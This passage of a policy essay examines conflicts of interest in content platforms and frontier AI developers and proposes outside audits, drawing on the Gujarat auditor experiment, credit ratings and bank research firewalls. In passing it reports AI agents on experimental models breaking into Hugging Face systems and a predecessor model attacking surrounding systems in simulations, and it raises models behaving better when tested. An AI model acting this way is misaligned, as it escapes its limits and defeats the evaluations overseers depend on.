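The charge is plausible for some parts of the plan. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. Amodei's plan is for frontier laboratories, so the harm to small competitors would depend on which companies the law counted as frontier laboratories. The waiting period, by contrast, would most hurt whichever company had the strongest model. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, which suggests that the idea doesn't favour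 Anthropic alone, although all four companies could benefit from keeping others out.

Anthropic's private lobbying gives critics better evidence. In October, Politico published a bill the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main existing bill. It wouldn't have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic told The Next Web that this last provision was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

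Amodei's proposals the following month sound stricter. He may have changed his mind, responded to the critics, or always wanted more than he thought Congress would pass. The useful comparison will be between his essay and the next draft Anthropic's lobbyists give legislators.

The present US system is voluntary on paper. An executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and said this wasn't a licence. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited a release at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concluded that the system amounts to licensing. The Information reported in November that the administration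 was refusing to release information about the testing. If the government publishes neither its standards nor its results, the public can't tell whether a model was released because it passed the tests or because its owner had better connections.

### Where the comparison fails

The best test of a platform was to compare how it treats clips from its own generator with how it treats clips from a rival's. This comparison isn't possible for AI developers, because each applies its framework only to its own models. The nearest substitute is for outsiders to check whether a company loosens its rules, or interprets them more leniently, when a competitor has just pulled ahead. With a handful of companies and a few revisions a year, finding a pattern would take a long time.

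Sampling is also much harder. Anyone can upload a video to YouTube and look for a label, but only the developer can test a model it hasn't released or monitor how its staff use one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models. Until a company lets investigators in or a court makes it hand over records, the public must rely mainly on the company's own account of its unreleased models and how its staff use them.

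Platforms make small mistakes constantly, so auditors can count them. But a catastrophe may never have happened, and a clean record is weak evidence that one won't. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Testers would need about three million tests without a failure to rule out a rate above one in a million. In OpenAI's simulated version of the task that led to the break-in, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while its predecessor did so in 56% of tests. That is a large improvement, but it can't show that the risk is tiny. A model might also behave better when it can tell it is being tested.

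Developers may have a stronger reason than platforms to prevent the worst outcomes, because a developer whose model caused a disaster could lose everything. Suppose a month of extra testing would cost a company $500 million in profit and cut the chance of a $500 billion disaster from 0.3% to 0.1%. The testing would spare the public an expected $1 billion in harm. If the company is worth $200 billion, it can lose no more than that, so the testing would save it an expected $400 million. The company would bear 40% of the damage, compared with 5% in the earlier example, where a fake clip cost a shop owner 20 and the company expected to pay only 1. It would still do better by releasing the model now, because the testing would cost it more than it saved.

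Competition weakens even this incentive. A developer that expects a less careful rival to cause the same disaster a few months later sees less to gain from waiting, because it could suffer the consequences either way.

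## Choosing safeguards that work when the rule-maker profits

When a company profits from releasing a model early or enforcing a rule loosely, its own promises are weak protection, because it can reinterpret or drop them. Outside safeguards can address different failures by changing who checks the company, who can overrule it, and what the public learns.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Suits |
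|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors the company doesn't choose | Reviewers who want to be rehired | Higher fees | Both |
| Splitting the company | Generator revenue swaying a host's rules | Lost benefits of running both | Platforms |
| Barriers between teams | Sales staff overruling enforcers | Smaller safety budgets, less shared knowledge | Both |
| Ban on favouring own products | Leniency towards the company's own generator | Constant monitoring | Platforms |
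| Researcher access and published rates | Outsiders unable to measure enforcement | Privacy risks, staff time | Mostly platforms |
| Risk assessment before launch | Foreseeable harm | Delay | Both |
| Whistleblower protection | Warnings that never leave the company | Some mistaken or selective claims | Both |
| Evaluators inside the company | Unreleased models that nobody else can test | Security risks, divided loyalties | AI developers |

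### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly outside audits since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution three times a year. An auditor could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, compared with ten under the Digital Services Act, and could lose certification for false reports.

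These rules didn't produce honest audits. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 plants under the new system for two years and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

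1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

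Near the end, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system. They found that auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 73% of plants at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Better auditors can't explain the drop, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants under the new one.

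About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution did not clearly change. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

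The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant slightly over the limit, but when readings were over ten times the limit, it closed, disconnected or threatened to close the plant in more than 70% of cases. Honest audits therefore seem to have worked where plants expected punishment. A truthful report that YouTube had left half of Veo's clips unlabelled might achieve little if nobody could penalise Google.

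The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, but the researchers didn't randomise their timing. They also expected the parts to depend on each other. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the rechecks. A government that copied only the central fund couldn't expect the same result.

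Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could choose who audited which plant. India's national audit rules of 2025 bar auditors from having other ties to the industries they audit, but Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't mention the conflict of interest that comes from who pays the auditors.

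The system would work well for label audits because a second tester can upload the same clips and compare results, much as the colleges repeated pollution readings. It would work less well for AI developers because, although a second team can rerun a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, no measurement can determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Who should pay: evidence from credit ratings

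Credit rating agencies judge how likely bond issuers are to repay what they borrow. Most charge the issuer, which creates the same conflict of interest as a platform paying its auditor. Until 1974, however, Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors while Moody's charged issuers. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P charged investors, and rose to match them after it began charging issuers. They rose only for bonds on which S&P expected higher fees or whose credit quality was lower, as expected from a conflict of interest.

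Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they began charging issuers. One possible reason is that issuers give more information to an agency they hire. Similarly, a company may share less with an auditor it dislikes, unless the law compels the company to answer.

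Charging someone else can create a different bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that investors' preferences can sway the ratings they pay for. If a government controlled a central audit fund, auditors might try to please ministers, who may want fewer deepfakes of themselves or a quick release for a favored domestic AI company. Random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks would limit that influence too.

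### Splitting companies and banning favouritism

If Google had to sell YouTube, the new owner would have no Veo revenue to protect. This would change decisions that depended on that revenue, as in the earlier worked example where owning a generator made it profitable to keep harmful clips. YouTube would still earn advertising revenue, and at Meta, advertising revenue explained the company's leniency towards scams better than its generators did. A separate YouTube could also recreate the conflict by taking a commission on Veo subscriptions.

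Economists have studied a similar question about Amazon, which runs a marketplace and sells its own products there. In *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?*, Hagiu, Teh and Wright (2022) modelled a ban on doing both. They found that the ban can leave buyers worse off, even if the marketplace copies sellers' products and steers buyers towards its own versions.

The main reason is that the marketplace's product holds down other sellers' prices. Etro (2023), in *e-Commerce platforms and self-preferencing*, gives formulas for a simple case. If a product costs $10 to supply, one outside seller offers it, and each 1% price rise cuts sales by 3%, the marketplace's most profitable commission is one-third. The seller charges $22.50, pays $7.50 in commission and makes $5 after costs.

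If the marketplace can supply the same product at the same cost, its most profitable price is $15. The seller has to match that price, which leaves $10 after commission, just enough to cover costs. Banning the marketplace from selling would return the price to $22.50. The seller would gain $5 per sale, and each buyer would pay $7.50 more.

A marketplace can harm buyers by hiding better offers. Hagiu and colleagues found that preventing copying and favouritism usually works better than a complete ban.

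Other models lead to different conclusions. In *Hybrid Platform Model*, Anderson and Bedre-Defolie find that a marketplace charges sellers higher fees when its own product improves, and that banning it from selling its own products benefits consumers. In *Self-Preferencing and Welfare in Hybrid Platforms*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) find that even a ban on favouritism can backfire, because the marketplace may raise its commission and drive too many sellers away. Etro is sceptical of simple bans in his survey, but has disclosed consulting work for Amazon.

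The model by Hagiu and colleagues applies only partly to content rules. Its case against a ban depends on prices, but viewers don't pay for individual clips on YouTube. Veo may make rival generators cheaper, but it could do so without sharing an owner with YouTube. The model also leaves out people who are neither buyers nor sellers, such as a woman whose face appears in someone else's fake video. It therefore can't show that splitting Google would be bad for the public.

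The two narrower remedies are more useful. Training a generator on someone's uploads resembles copying a seller's product, so the closest equivalent to a ban on copying would let uploaders refuse to have their work used for training. A ban on favouritism would require YouTube to treat clips made with Veo the same way as similar clips made with rival generators. But YouTube could comply by being equally lenient to everyone, so the ban also needs a minimum standard.

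A split or a ban on favouritism would be of little use with AI developers, because their safety rules cover only their own models. The nearest equivalent to a split is to let an outside body make some release decisions.

### Barriers inside a company

Investment banks faced a related conflict in the dot-com boom. Their analysts advised investors which shares to buy, while their bankers sought fees from the companies that issued them. GAO's *Securities Research* (2012) describes regulators' allegations that 12 firms had let bankers pressure analysts into publishing misleading research. Settlements in 2003 and 2004 required the firms to separate their analysts from their bankers. Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* lists information barriers, funding for independent research and standard disclosures among the requirements.

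Regulators considered fully separating research from banking but rejected the idea because research didn't pay for itself, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Do the Wall Street Settlements Sell Some Investors Short?*. Law professor John Coffee pointed out that banking still subsidised analysts' salaries, so some conflict of interest remained.

The barriers seem to have reduced bias but not eliminated it. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) found that analysts whose banks did business with a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares, but were still reluctant to criticise it. Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017) found that bias fell substantially at the banks that had settled but persisted at others. These studies compared periods and banks and didn't assign barriers at random, so other changes after the dot-com crash may explain part of the improvement.

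An industry group, ICSA, expected the new rules to reduce research budgets and the number of companies that analysts covered. A safety team that loses its allies in the rest of the company could face similar cuts. OpenAI's safety researchers got far less computing power than the company had promised them, and Meta disbanded a successful team that policed Chinese advertisements. A useful barrier would therefore stop sales managers from giving a safety team orders and also guarantee its budget.

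The settlement also had legal force that voluntary safety frameworks lack. In December 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission consented to end the remaining requirements, but the change still needed court approval, according to the SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). By then, a newer industry rule covered the same conflict. Cook argues in *Time to Move On* that this made the old requirements unnecessary, although Cook runs FINRA, which wrote the newer rule. An AI developer can change its framework without a court's approval or a replacement in place.

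### Access, disclosure and warnings

Researchers need protection from retaliation when they test a platform. X's owner sued a group that studied the site, and AlgorithmWatch says X blocked its research. A law could bar companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts if they follow published rules on protecting privacy and using harmless test material. This would cost little and help researchers test publicly available AI models, but it wouldn't reveal companies' internal decisions or help with unreleased models.

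Platforms should also publish how many clips from their own generators people upload, and what share of those clips they label or remove. A company could raise its reported label rate by counting only the clips it recognised. Testers can check for this by uploading clips themselves. Suppose they post 200 Veo clips and YouTube's count includes only 150. If those clips are typical, YouTube is missing a quarter of Veo's clips, so a reported total of 3 million should be about 4 million. If YouTube labelled 2.7 million, its label rate would be about 68%, not 90%.

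A risk assessment before launch could have caught the dangers of Grok's editing feature. The Digital Services Act already requires one for some features, but X's reports left Grok out. An assessment is harder to ignore if it names the person who approved the launch and records each objection, and if the company has to publish it within a few months. Assessments delay launches, but the delay can be short for a feature that resembles existing ones. The same requirement suits AI developers if it also covers risky experiments, since the Hugging Face break-in happened before release.

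Whistleblower protection helps expose what assessments omit, such as the revenue figures in Meta's internal documents. It should protect staff who report to regulators and ban contracts that stop them from doing so. California's frontier AI law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but it may not protect someone who raises concerns about deepfakes on a platform. Leaks can be selective, so a regulator should ask for the surrounding records before acting on one.

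Amodei's proposal includes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see problems before anyone had to leak them. But these evaluators may come to think like the people they check. Duflo and colleagues discuss research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own experiment is more hopeful, since the same auditors became more honest under new terms, but they spent only about three days a year at each plant.

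### Proposals to audit frontier AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent proposal. It would give outside auditors secure access to non-public information so they could verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate the developers' practices against relevant standards. The audits would also cover models that companies use only internally, protection against theft, and how managers make safety decisions.

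The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), Level 1 involves limited access and resembles the outside testing developers already use. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline and Level 2 as the near-term goal for leading developers. Readers could learn from an audit's level how much the auditor was able to check, which they can't learn from the phrase "independently tested".

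Better access doesn't by itself make an auditor independent. In Gujarat, auditors could already enter the plants and measure their pollution, but they still filed false reports. An AI audit system therefore also needs rules on who chooses and pays the auditors.

### A design for a dual-role platform

The following design is for a company such as Google. The numbers are starting points that a pilot could improve.

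A regulator approves a pool of testers and draws one at random every six months. Google pays a fixed levy to the regulator, which pays the tester a flat fee. Another tester repeats a random 20% of the checks. If the original tester invented ten results, the recheck would include at least one of them about 89% of the time.

In each round, the tester uploads 300 realistic Veo clips, 300 from rivals that mark their output and 300 real videos. The target is for 95% of the Veo clips to carry a label that viewers can see without clicking. To allow for chance, Google fails only if the result is below 92%. If the clips were independent, a company with a true rate of 95% would fail about 1% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% would fail about 85% of the time. The tester also reports pairs of similar borderline clips, one from Veo and one from a rival, and compares the decisions.

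After a failure, Google has 30 days to fix the problem. If it fails again, it can't add Veo features to YouTube until it passes. Any new tool for altering pictures of real people needs a published assessment and a test with consenting adults before launch. If a tool repeatedly produces illegal intimate images, the regulator can order Google to switch it off within a day, and Google can appeal afterwards.

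The regulator publishes the test results and raw records after each round. Each quarter, Google publishes label, removal and demonetization rates for Veo's clips and for the rivals' clips it can identify.

Google could still try to game the system:

| Tactic | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Spot the testers' accounts and treat them better | Use volunteers' established accounts |
| Label almost everything | Fail the company if it labels more than 1% of real videos |
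| Move a risky tool to another app | Apply the order to every service the company owns |
| Lobby to remove strict testers from the pool | Require published reasons and allow an appeal |

### A design for an AI developer

A public audit body assigns each AI developer a team, chosen at random from those with no recent ties to the company. All leading developers pay for the audits through a levy on their AI revenue. Each team stays for two years, because learning how a developer works takes months. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields for the same reason. Team members can't own shares in any developer, and they must wait two years after leaving before joining one.

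Some of the team work inside the company. They can test models with the refusals removed, read the records of AI agents and see how much computing power the safety staff asked for and got. A separate team repeats a fifth of the tests.

The developer must publish its release standard at least 60 days before relying on it, so outsiders can challenge it first. OpenAI didn't give them that chance with Astra. If the evaluators find that a model falls short, or can't tell whether it does, the developer must wait 30 days before releasing it or using it more widely inside the company. The evaluators can also stop a dangerous experiment immediately. The developer can appeal to a judge, who must rule within ten days. Only the regulator can extend the delay.

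If a new model would bring in $5 billion a year, a 30-day delay would cost about $410 million in revenue. That cost is a good reason for a time limit and a quick appeal, since evaluators will sometimes be wrong. They may also be too cautious, because the public would blame them for a disaster but might never notice a needless delay.

The audit body publishes a short opinion on the day of release and a full report within 90 days. The developer can ask it to remove dangerous details and trade secrets, but the evaluators state whether the omissions affect their conclusions, as METR's investigators did. The report also states how many safety objections managers overruled and what each was about.

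A developer could write a standard so vague that no model would fail it, so the evaluators need the power to reject any standard they can't test. The developer could also supply records slowly and then complain about the delay, so the 30 days should start only when the evaluators have what they asked for, and the judge should settle disputes about unreasonable requests. Models that behave better when they recognise a test are harder to deal with. Evaluators can compare test results with records of ordinary use inside the company, but a model that behaved well until after release could still escape detection.

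### Skill, secrecy and small companies

Many useful checks need little expertise, though companies often argue that outsiders lack the skill to judge them. Two people ran Indicator's audit of labels on five platforms. In Gujarat, the same auditors reported more accurately when their incentives changed, so lack of skill wasn't the main problem there. For AI developers, the shortage of qualified auditors is real. Fortune identifies it as a challenge for Brundage's proposal, and people who understand frontier models can usually earn more by building them. Audits should therefore begin with the few most capable models while a central fund pays enough to train more evaluators.

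Secrecy is a stronger objection, because a stolen model could do more harm than a missed audit finding. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), which drew on workshops and other work with 39 experts, matches types of access to their risks. Evaluators can do much of their work on the developer's machines, without taking a copy of the model. Anthropic already lets at least 200 employees read each unredacted risk report, so adding five evaluators would increase the number of readers by at most 2.5%. Evaluators who need deeper access should undergo the same security checks as the developer's staff.

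Critics who say strict duties favour large firms are right that fixed costs fall hardest on start-ups. A levy of 0.01% of revenue would avoid much of this problem, since a company with $50 billion in revenue would pay $5 million and one with $100 million would pay $10,000. An audit would still take up the smaller company's staff time, so the duties should depend on what a product can do. A small firm with a harmless image filter shouldn't need evaluators in its office, but a small firm whose app undresses people in photographs can do serious harm.
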